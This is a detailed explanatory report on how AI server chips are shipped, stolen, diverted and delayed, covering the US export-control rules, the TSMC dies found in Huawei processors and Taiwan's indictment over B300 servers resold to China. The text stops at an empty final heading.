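# Theft, diversion and delay of AI chip shipments, and the rules meant to prevent them

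## How an AI chip travels from the foundry to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs such chips but owns no factory. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* lists two manufacturers able to make them, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Most of the chips start in Taiwan and reach their users inside AI servers, computers that usually hold eight of them. On the way they pass through many companies and often several countries. Thieves steal some shipments, some buyers send the goods on to parties that US law bars from having them, and other shipments wait months for a licence or a customs decision. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the trade, chiefly to keep the most powerful chips out of China, where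 a server can now sell for twice its American price.

### The route

TSMC prints the chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer using the customer's design files. Each wafer yields dozens of large dies, the rectangles of circuitry at the heart of the chips. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then cuts the wafer, tests the dies and mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which other manufacturers supply. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank newsletter, lists one processor die in Nvidia's H200 and two in the newer B300.

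The packaged chips go onto a circuit board, usually eight to a board. Nvidia sells these boards to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, and also sells complete servers under the DGX name. The server maker adds ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and a case. The finished server weighs well over 100 kilograms, too heavy for one person to carry off, and travels on a pallet.

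From there the server may go straight to the company that ordered it, or through a distributor and a reseller. Most servers this valuable travel by air. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport but seldom owns the aircraft, books the shipment. Customs officers process the declarations at each end, a trucking company handles the last leg, and technicians install the server in a rack. In this report, goods are "in transit" from the time they leave the foundry until they are installed at the site that the seller or the regulator approved.

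Contracts differ and companies rarely publish them, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

| Stage | Usual owner | Who holds the goods | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer and packaging | Foundry until delivery, then the chip designer | Foundry or packaging company | Foundry, for the goods and for knowing its customer |
| Board and server assembly | Chip designer, then the server maker | Contract manufacturer or server maker | The holder, to the owner, under contract |
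| Distribution | Distributor or reseller | Seller's or forwarder's warehouse | Each seller, for checking its buyer |
| Air or sea freight | Seller or buyer, as the contract provides | Forwarder, cargo handlers, carrier | Carrier for loss, exporter for licence and declaration |
| Customs | No change | Customs service or bonded warehouse | Importer, for the declaration and duty |
| Truck | Seller or buyer | Trucking company | Trucking company, for loss |
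| Data centre | Buyer, or a leasing company | Data centre operator | Buyer and user, for keeping to the declared use |

The standard trade terms that companies write into sales contracts set the point at which the risk of loss passes from seller to buyer, but they leave ownership to the rest of the contract. One company can therefore own a server on a truck while another bears the loss if it is lost or stolen. The international convention on air freight caps the carrier's liability by weight, at some tens of dollars a kilogram unless the shipper declares a higher value. For a server worth half a million dollars, that comes to a few thousand dollars, and insurance has to cover the rest.

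A company is liable under the US rules if it knows of a violation or knows that one is likely, and one employee's knowledge counts as the company's, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This rule is weakest at the start of the route, in the foundry. CSET says foundries have no technology for determining a chip's computing power from its design file, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them.

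### The papers that travel with a server

A sale begins with a purchase order, which lists the goods, the price and the delivery address. The order is good evidence of who ordered what, but not of who will operate the chips. The seller therefore asks for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will operate the chips (the end user), where, and for what purpose. It normally includes a promise not to pass the goods on. Much export screening relies on this statement, although it is only a promise. A false statement helps prosecutors afterwards because it is signed, but it stops a shipment only if someone checks it in time.

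The invoice and packing list give the price and the contents of each crate. The carrier then issues a transport document, either an air waybill for a flight or a bill of lading for a ship, which proves that it accepted a given number of packages, of a given weight, on a given day. The document does not prove what was in them, because the carrier relies on the shipper's description. Some bills of lading, but no air waybills, also entitle the holder to claim the cargo. A freight forwarder often combines several customers' shipments under one master air waybill that names the forwarder as sender and its agent abroad as recipient. The real parties appear only on a second waybill that the forwarder issues, so an investigator who has only the airline's record may not learn whose server it was.

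The exporter files a declaration with the country of departure, and the importer files one with the country of arrival. Because different parties write them for different governments, comparing the two can reveal that a server left one country for another but never arrived, a sign that it may have been stolen or diverted. Both declarations carry a tariff code from the Harmonized System, an international list of goods. Governments use the code to set duties and compile trade statistics, but it is too imprecise to trace AI chips well. Heading 8471 covers computers in general, and an AI server can share its full code with a much less powerful computer. US export controls use separate codes, with 3A090 covering advanced AI chips and 4A090 covering the computers built around them.

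Serial numbers link the paperwork to physical objects. The server, the board and the chip each have one, and the manufacturer can match it to a first sale. A number read from a running machine is strong evidence of where that unit is. A number on a sticker is weaker evidence, because someone can move the sticker to another server.

Even a full set of these documents does not amount to a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item at each step and its condition at each handover. Commercial freight seldom meets that standard. According to Verisk CargoNet, a company that tracks cargo theft, loads worth several million dollars routinely move as ordinary dry freight with no special security (Tom's Hardware, *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*).

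### Theft, diversion and delay

Theft is taking a shipment without the owner's consent. In June 2026 a tip led the sheriff's office of Cook County, Illinois, to a truck yard near Chicago, where investigators recovered two trailers with an estimated $1.3 million of data centre equipment. One held copper wire that officials believe was stolen in Alabama, and its GPS tracker was still transmitting, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*. The victim of a theft like this wants the goods back and has good reason to call the police and the insurer at once. The owner also cooperates with measures against theft, including guards, locks, trackers and better checks on truckers.

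Diversion is sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed, and usually the buyer is behind it. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a digest of other outlets' reporting. In a diversion the seller has been paid and the buyer has received what it ordered, so nobody reports a loss. Often the named buyer is a pass-through company, which orders goods as if for itself and hands them to a hidden customer. Transshipment, moving goods through a third country, is lawful in itself but makes them harder to trace. Guarding the truck would not prevent diversion, because the truck is taking the servers where the buyer wants them. Vetting the buyer before the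 sale and carrying out an end-use check after it can work. In an end-use check, the seller or a government inspects whether the machines are where the buyer promised they would be.

Shipments can also be delayed while the goods remain with their rightful owner and on a declared route. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's H200 had approval from both Washington and Beijing for sale in China, but no units had shipped because the two sides disagreed over the conditions, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Digital Today, a technology news outlet, reported instead that China's government had not allowed the imports. On either account, only officials could release the goods, by settling the terms. Measures against diversion can also worsen delay and theft, because every added check takes time and freight is easier to steal while it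 sits in a warehouse.

### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the US rules on this trade, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules apply to goods in the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. To cover a chip made in Taiwan, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (April 2026 version) sets three conditions for a foreign-made item to fall under the regulations. First, it must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which some essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. AI chips generally meet both criteria, because their designers use American design software and TSMC's factories use American machines. Second, the item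 must belong to a listed class, which includes advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The third condition is the destination, which for these goods can be "any location worldwide".

Whether a shipment covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on the chip, the country and the parties, and BIS can apply this test again each time the goods move. A shipment of covered goods from one foreign country to another is a re-export, so flying a server from Taiwan to Singapore counts as one even if the server never enters the United States, and sending it on to China counts as another. If goods only pass through a country on the way, BIS treats them as bound for their final destination. If a company in Singapore hands the server to a different user in the same city, the EAR count this as an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence. Local law applies as well.

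BIS had extended the rule in the same way in 2020, to chips that any firm made for the Chinese company Huawei with US technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The later rules covered chips based on their level of computing power instead of the company they were made for.

### How the rules measure a chip

That level is expressed as total processing performance, or TPP. To find it, take the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Repeat this for every length the chip supports and keep the highest result. The count allows no credit for shortcuts that skip over zeros in the data. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's article, gives the H200 a speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, hence:

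989.5 × 16 = 15,832

A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without the multiplication by bit length, its score would double with no gain in real capacity. The Standard reports that the B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 56,000 if that figure involves no shortcuts. MUFG puts the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market, at roughly 2,400.

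CSET points out that the calculation of total processing performance (TPP) extends up to the circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rules by spreading the work over several weaker chips on one board. Manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a single-die chip may leave the factory with a lower TPP than its die had on the wafer.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

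The October 2022 rule covered exports to China and Macau. It restricted a chip only if it both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data quickly with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the reasoning that AI capability came from the quality of the chips multiplied by the number a builder could link together. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, keeping their processing performance but reducing the speed at which they exchanged data to 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and sold them there lawfully.

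BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. It separates modern, efficient chips from old ones that reach the same TPP by being larger. A lighter procedure applied to a band of chips below these limits. Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, whose TPP is at the lower edge of that band.

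The wider geographic scope mattered more for diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement well beyond China, to 43 more countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, also now needed a licence for these chips wherever they took delivery. A company in Singapore or Malaysia with no such parent needed no licence to buy them for itself. In much of Southeast Asia, the need for a licence therefore depended on who the real buyer was, which pass-through companies exist to hide.

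The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have closed this gap by requiring licences almost everywhere. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close US partners were exempt. Most other countries could buy through a scheme of approved data centres, within a cap on total computing power, while applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule on Southeast Asia and remote access. The direct product rule kept its worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

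The US tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export the H20 there, then in August approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000, such as the H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It still did not allow sales of the B300, and buyers in China turned to the black market for it.

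### The price gap

A DGX B300 server, with eight chips, costs roughly $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware. These are traders' figures, and Nvidia publishes no official price. Reuters' sources put the Chinese price at 7 million yuan, about $1 million. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* quotes the *Financial Times* as giving a Chinese price of $1.1 million and a usual American price of only $400,000. The price gap is roughly $450,000 to $700,000 per server, before the cost of getting it to China.

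Most of that gap is recent. According to The Standard, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025, or some $570,000 at the report's exchange rate, compared with $500,000 in the United States. That premium of about $70,000 had grown more than sixfold by the spring. The report's sources blamed strong demand from Chinese technology companies and a crackdown on smuggling that had dried up supply. The crackdown had so raised the reward for anyone still able to deliver a server.

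A thief with a route to China can make more from each server than a diverter, who has to buy it first and earns only the difference between the legal price and the black-market price. Stolen cargo normally sells at a steep discount, but a truckload of restricted AI hardware may sell for more on the black market than it would legally.

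## Chips made at TSMC that ended up with Huawei

Chips can be diverted before they are finished or built into servers. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Matching dies later turned up inside AI processors sold by Huawei, which US rules had cut off from TSMC since 2020. The House Select Committee on China (2026), in a letter from its chairman to BIS, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo denies any connection, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

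### How a teardown exposed the match

Huawei's Ascend 910B is one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), citing people familiar with the unpublished findings, reported that in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart at least one 910B and identified a die inside it as made by TSMC. In such teardowns, analysts typically open the package, photograph the die and measure its features, which differ between foundries' manufacturing processes.

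The discovery alone did not prove a breach, because TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei while that was still legal. The new find could also have been old stock, a possibility raised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. That became less likely within days, when Reuters reported that Sophgo had ordered a chip from TSMC that matched the one in the Huawei processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* By Reuters' account, TSMC went to the US government only after TechInsights, an outside laboratory, had made its finding, so TSMC's own customer checks had missed the problem.

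Huawei and TSMC both denied having worked together in recent years. Sophgo was not on a US restricted list at the time. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo said on its website it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TSMC's denial is compatible with the committee's account, because TSMC would have dealt only with Sophgo, but Sophgo's denial contradicts that account.

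The committee says Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers and Huawei obtained "millions" of dies. Both figures are estimates from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, rather than TSMC's sales records. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, cites analysts who estimate nearly 3 million dies. It also says Huawei plans for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, so the Sophgo orders would have covered almost two years at that rate.

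Huawei was apparently still using dies made by TSMC long after TSMC stopped supplying them. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the newer Ascend 910C. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC made their dies.

### The penalty

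In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. Tweakers' Dutch account of that story cites an analyst who held TSMC responsible because the risk that the technology would reach a company like Huawei was too high. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in such sales.

BIS has applied that ratio before. In February 2026 it announced a $252.5 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, over about $126 million of goods shipped to a restricted Chinese chipmaker. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* ranks that penalty among the agency's largest, and a $1 billion fine would be about four times as big. In August 2026 the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential", and neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced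 a settlement since. The United States did put Sophgo on the Entity List, which bars exporters from sending it controlled goods without a licence.

### Why a freight check would not have caught it

On the committee's account, a customs officer who opened one of TSMC's consignments for Sophgo would have found papers that correctly named TSMC as the maker and Sophgo as the customer. The dies would have matched the purchase order, and the delivery address would have been the one Sophgo gave. Nobody needed to hide, relabel or reroute anything, because only the end user was false, and nothing in the crate could have shown that the dies were meant for Huawei.

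Sophgo may also have misdescribed the chip's performance. The committee says that before 2025 a front company "could simply lie" to a foundry about specifications. An officer cannot tell a die's computing power by looking at it, and a foundry can hardly judge it from the design file. BIS says contracts can forbid the foundry from analysing that file.

The chip Sophgo ordered from TSMC closely resembled the Ascend 910 that TSMC had once made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. This was a clue that customs lacked. If its contracts permitted, TSMC could have compared new orders with the old designs of customers it was no longer allowed to supply. That check should happen at the design stage, months before any chips ship.

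### The foundry due diligence rule

Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the control limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a separate packaging company to build them into a more powerful product.

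The rule BIS issued in January 2025 reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging firm shipping such a chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip and needs a licence, whatever the destination. The rule would have covered Sophgo's dies, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process. BIS based the test on the manufacturing process because a foundry always knows which process it used, whatever the customer claims.

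The presumption no longer applies if BIS trusts the designer, or if a trusted packager attests that the finished chip is too small to be an AI processor.

| Who vouches | Condition under the January 2025 rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has vetted the company and put it on a list | Still open |
| Authorized designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and reports to BIS through the foundry | Still open, for a limited time |
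| Foundry that packages the chip itself | Packaging outside China and other embargoed countries, and a transistor count below the limit | Closed to designers in many countries |
| Approved packaging firm | The same transistor limit | Closed to designers in many countries |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. To join, a designer sends BIS details of its identity, ownership and record-keeping and certifies that it will follow the rules. A committee of several US agencies then reviews the designer's compliance history, business relationships and ability to prevent diversion, and considers whether to inspect its premises. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot apply.

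Authorized status was meant to be temporary, for chip designers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not yet vetted. The designer gives its details to the foundry, which fills in a questionnaire and reports the products and quantities to BIS every quarter. The questionnaire covers whether the company is genuine, whether it matches a US screening list, and warning signs such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer paying too much. Under BIS's original plan, only companies that had applied for approval would have the status from April 2026, and it would end 180 days after they applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

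Packaging and test firms, known in the trade as OSATs, gained a formal duty under the rule. An approved one can clear a chip by attesting to its transistor count, and the first list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC itself. The packager is well placed to do this because it knows how many dies go into the finished product. It does not have to count transistors one by one. The rule multiplies the number that the process can fit into a square millimetre by the area of the die. At roughly 90 million per square millimetre, a common figure for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a die of 200 square millimetres comes to:

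90 million × 200 = 18 billion

A chip with a single die of 18 billion transistors is below the limit of 30 billion, so it passes. Two such dies in one package total 36 billion and fail, which closes the gap that worried BIS. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer, and a large AI die would have failed the transistor test, so TSMC would have needed a licence. A front company in Taiwan or Europe with a concealed Chinese owner would be harder to catch, because authorized status depends on what the designer says about its parent. Until BIS vets the company, the questionnaire is the main safeguard against such a lie.

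### Eighteen months of doubt

The January 2025 rule created the presumption but relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether a foundry that failed to rebut the presumption still needed a licence.

In a July letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that BIS had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). John Moolenaar, the House committee's Republican chairman, wrote in August that foundries might exploit an ambiguity but that, to the committee's knowledge, they had followed the rule. Neither letter identifies a confirmed diversion during the gap.

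According to Warren's letter, the head of BIS had testified in July that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be illegal in any case. That prohibition does little when the foundry does not know its customer is a front, which is the situation the presumption was written to address.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access requires a foundry or packaging firm to get a licence before sending a controlled data-centre chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. This requirement no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule.

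Under the new rule, according to the National Law Review (2026), an attestation from a foundry or packaging firm no longer clears a chip if its designer is in one of three country groups, which include China and many other countries that BIS considers risky, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of those places. Foundries and packaging firms therefore have to screen their existing customers again, checking where each customer and its ultimate parent are based.

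### A small designer in Malaysia

A hypothetical company in Penang has fifteen engineers, who design a chip for factory cameras. The die measures 100 square millimetres and TSMC makes it on its 7-nanometre process, so it counts as having 9 billion transistors. The chip has no high-bandwidth memory, and nobody would train a large AI model on it.

Until November 2026, TSMC could send the wafers to ASE in Taiwan, and neither company would need a licence if ASE attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That attestation no longer counts, because the designer is in Malaysia. The designer cannot become authorized either, because Malaysia is not an eligible country. It can apply to BIS for approval, but until BIS grants it, TSMC needs a licence to ship the camera chip, just as it would for a data-centre processor.

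A Dutch company with the same design could still use ASE's attestation. Opening a Dutch subsidiary would not help the Malaysian firm, because BIS also looks at the ultimate parent.

### The burden on honest designers

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the US chip industry, raised this kind of problem well before the November rule. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and offered to exclude from the exemption any with high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as direct links between dies. That exclusion largely addresses BIS's fear that someone would combine small dies into a large processor, and the exemption would have covered the camera chip.

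The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It suggested a limit of 600 bare dies, or ten wafers, per customer in each production run. At 600 dies a run, Sophgo would have needed about 5,000 runs to obtain 3 million dies, so the exemption appears to pose little security risk.

Its request to leave out "dummy" transistors is less persuasive. These transistors do no computing and only help the factory process the wafer evenly. But BIS's formula uses die area so that nobody has to rely on the designer's description of what is inside, and subtracting the dummies would mean relying on that description again.

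Another complaint is that the foundry must have the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers, so the packager can vouch only for the chip it plans to finish. But BIS has a second chance to catch an error, because the packager must overcome the same presumption when it ships the finished chip.

Israeli designers have a stronger grievance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that they cannot become authorized because Israel is not an eligible country. The law firm expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that have not already been approved. Nothing in the Sophgo case suggests that they deserve more suspicion than designers in Taiwan.

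Israeli designers can still apply for approval. BIS would rather vet designers in advance than leave foundries to guess about them, and the Sophgo orders are good evidence for that approach. But vetting takes time. When BIS postponed its deadline in April 2026, it said it needed longer to process applications, and it expected the extension to add only about 20 approved designers. An Israeli start-up could miss its production slot while it waits, with no gain to security if the company is honest. Applicants from Taiwan and the eligible partner countries can keep working for 180 days while BIS considers their applications. Giving Israeli applicants the same temporary status, with the same quarterly reports, would reduce the harm. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

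## The 130 servers sold in Taiwan for a site that could not run them

TSMC had little evidence beyond Sophgo's word of who would use the dies. A company that sells finished servers can check more, because it can visit the data centre and see whether the machines would fit there. Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff on such a visit in Taiwan in September 2025. Super Micro then sold the buyer 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of them went on to China. At eight chips a server, that is 592 of the order's 1,040 chips.

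On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted employees of both companies, accusing them of helping the buyer pass the checks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. According to *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, this is Taiwan's first known crackdown on the black market in AI chips. The case is separate from the New York prosecution of Super Micro associates.

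### Eight defendants or nine

Some news reports count eight defendants and others nine, because one person is charged only in a related case. According to the prosecutors' statement, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026), eight people face charges of breach of trust and document forgery over the exports, and the ninth faces charges over money taken from a distributor.

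That ninth defendant is a man surnamed Ho, who runs a small electronics firm. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly issued four false invoices, which moved about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) out of Albatron, the distributor that handled the order. Prosecutors charged two of the eight export defendants in the Ho case as well. The owner of the company that bought the servers is on the run, and prosecutors had not indicted him when they announced the charges.

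The table lists the eight export defendants by surname. The sentences are those prosecutors have requested, as listed in *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

| Defendant | Position | Alleged part | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Requested the servers and reported the inspection as complete | 5 years |
| Lin | Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan unit | Coached the buyer through the review | 5 years |
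| Wang | Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan unit | Found out about the resale and took a share | 5 years |
| Wang | Head of the trading company Long Wins | Brought in a Chinese customer | 5 years |
| Chen | President of the buyer, Flying Tiger | Signed the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Tsai | Project manager at the data centre company Chief Telecom | Made it look as if the buyer had rented enough space | 3 years |
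| Yu | Head of a customs clearance firm | Declared the exports and faked supporting papers | 18 months |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron | Advanced the money and found a Chinese customer | Leniency, after a confession |

### The checks on the buyer

Super Micro's Taiwan unit could sell these servers only to companies on Nvidia's whitelist of approved buyers. Buyers also had to sign an end-user statement and could not resell the servers. According to UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, the fullest published account of the indictment, the Taiwan offices and parent companies of both Super Micro and Nvidia had to complete a review before any sale. Sales and technical staff from both companies also had to inspect the site for any order of eight or more servers. To stay below that threshold, a buyer would have had to split a purchase of 130 servers into at least 19 orders.

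No government had to approve the sale. A Taiwanese company without a Chinese parent needed no US licence to buy the servers for its own use, and Taiwan's export permits cover only goods that leave the island. Until the servers moved again, the sellers' own checks were the only safeguard.

The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, was in the business of reselling servers, so its claim that it would operate 1,040 of Nvidia's most powerful chips was a warning sign. Prosecutors say they do not know how it got onto the whitelist. They allege that in February 2025 its owner and its president, both surnamed Chen, arranged to control a company in Japan so that they could send resold servers through it. By July the two had a customer for the servers, whom prosecutors have not identified, and had begun working out how to pass the review.

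### How the order got through

Lin allegedly told the Chens what the reviewers would ask for, so they could have the papers ready. On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president signed Super Micro's end-user statement. He listed Flying Tiger as the end user, Taiwan as the country of installation, and a rented room at Chief Telecom as the site. He also accepted that US export law applied to the servers and promised not to export them to anyone under US sanctions.

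According to Taiwan News, prosecutors valued the servers at about NT$10 million ($316,000) each, which would make the whole order worth about $41 million. Albatron, a distributor listed on the Taiwanese stock market, bought the servers for Flying Tiger and advanced the money. Super Micro therefore dealt with a familiar customer and did not examine where Flying Tiger's money came from. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, which summarises the prosecutors' press release, says Chang hid that the buyer was short of funds and that the payment came from a company in mainland China. If that is right, asking Albatron who would repay it might have ended the sale.

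Chang, Lin and Lu went to Chief Telecom for the inspection on 10 September with colleagues from Nvidia and Super Micro who, prosecutors say, suspected nothing. Flying Tiger showed the visitors a quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease. A quotation is an offer to rent out space at a certain price, and does not show that the customer has accepted it or paid a deposit, or that the data centre has reserved any power.

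The visitors saw a working data centre, but Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a report by the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, says the site lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 such servers. Chang then emailed Nvidia's headquarters that the inspection was complete and asked it to approve the order. UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億* adds that he sent the email before the review had finished. Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers, in lots of 2, 64 and 64.

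### The check an inspector could have made

An inspector could have exposed the problem with one multiplication. A server with eight B300 chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load. That is a typical figure for machines of this class, not one from the indictment. For the whole order:

130 × 14 kW = 1,820 kW

That is 1.8 megawatts before cooling, which commonly adds another 30% or more. Reports of the indictment do not give the amount of power Flying Tiger had supposedly rented, so outsiders cannot compare the two figures. But a data centre lease normally states how much power the customer may draw, and dividing that figure in kilowatts by 14 gives the number of servers the customer can run. For example, 20 ordinary racks of 8 kilowatts each provide 160 kilowatts, enough for 11 of these servers.

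The inspector would not have needed an exact figure for each server's power draw either. Even at 10 kilowatts each, the 130 servers would have required 1.3 megawatts, which is enough that the data centre's engineers would know whether they had reserved it. The inspector should ask them or the company's management. The project manager at Chief Telecom, who would have been the natural person to ask, is now one of the defendants.

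Because the servers came in three lots, the sellers could have checked the site between deliveries. Finding the first two servers switched on would have proved little, since they needed only 28 kilowatts, which almost any data centre could supply. After the second lot, the site should have had 66 servers drawing 924 kilowatts. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Super Micro delivered the three lots in January and March 2026. Prosecutors say all 66 servers from the first two lots had left Taiwan before the end of February. If an inspector had returned to Chief Telecom just before the March delivery, they would have found none of those servers, and Super Micro could have withheld the last 64.

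A power check tests whether a site could run the servers, not whether the buyer intends to run them there. A well-funded group could rent the capacity and leave it idle. At an assumed $150 per kilowatt a month, renting 1,820 kilowatts would cost $273,000 a month, or about $1.6 million for the six months from the inspection to the last delivery. The Flying Tiger resales allegedly made more than $21 million, so the group could have afforded it. A second visit after delivery is harder to defeat, because the buyer then has to keep the servers.

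### What the insiders did, and what they gained

The check by two companies gave so little protection because Nvidia's headquarters learned the result from Chang, whom prosecutors call the key figure in releasing the chips. Prosecutors say the technical staff who visited the site were honest. If those staff had reported directly to headquarters and attached the lease and the site's power capacity, Chang would have had to deceive his colleagues about each document instead of sending one email.

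Both Super Micro managers earned sales bonuses from the order, of about $63,000 and $84,000 according to Lianhe Zaobao. Super Micro rewarded them for a sale that broke its own rules. A company can reduce that incentive by holding back the bonus on a large order until someone outside the sales department confirms that the servers are running at the declared site.

After the first two servers arrived, Flying Tiger's original buyer could not pay. UDN reports that Flying Tiger feared losing its place on the whitelist if it did not complete the order, and Lu found it a customer in China. The head of Long Wins had a Chinese customer of his own. He then asked his friend Wang at Super Micro, who had not been part of the original plan, whether any servers were for sale. Wang searched Super Micro's internal system, saw that Albatron had some, and worked out that Lin's order was going to China.

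Two UDN reports differ on what Wang did next. In one, he hinted to Lin that he knew, and Lin offered him a share to keep him quiet. In the other, he threatened Lin and demanded some of the servers for his friend's customer. In both accounts, a salesman discovered the diversion by using Super Micro's own records, so its compliance department could have found it too. Servers sold to an end user should not appear as a distributor's available stock.

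Nvidia and Super Micro disagreed in public about who should have prevented the scheme. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arrived in Taipei a few days after the first arrests, in May, and said that Nvidia was "rigorous" in explaining the rules and that Super Micro had to do better. Super Micro replied that its policies were in line with those of companies like Nvidia, and called for industry-wide measures. About two months later, investigators detained an Nvidia manager. Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing, and both say they are working with the authorities.

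### Where the servers went

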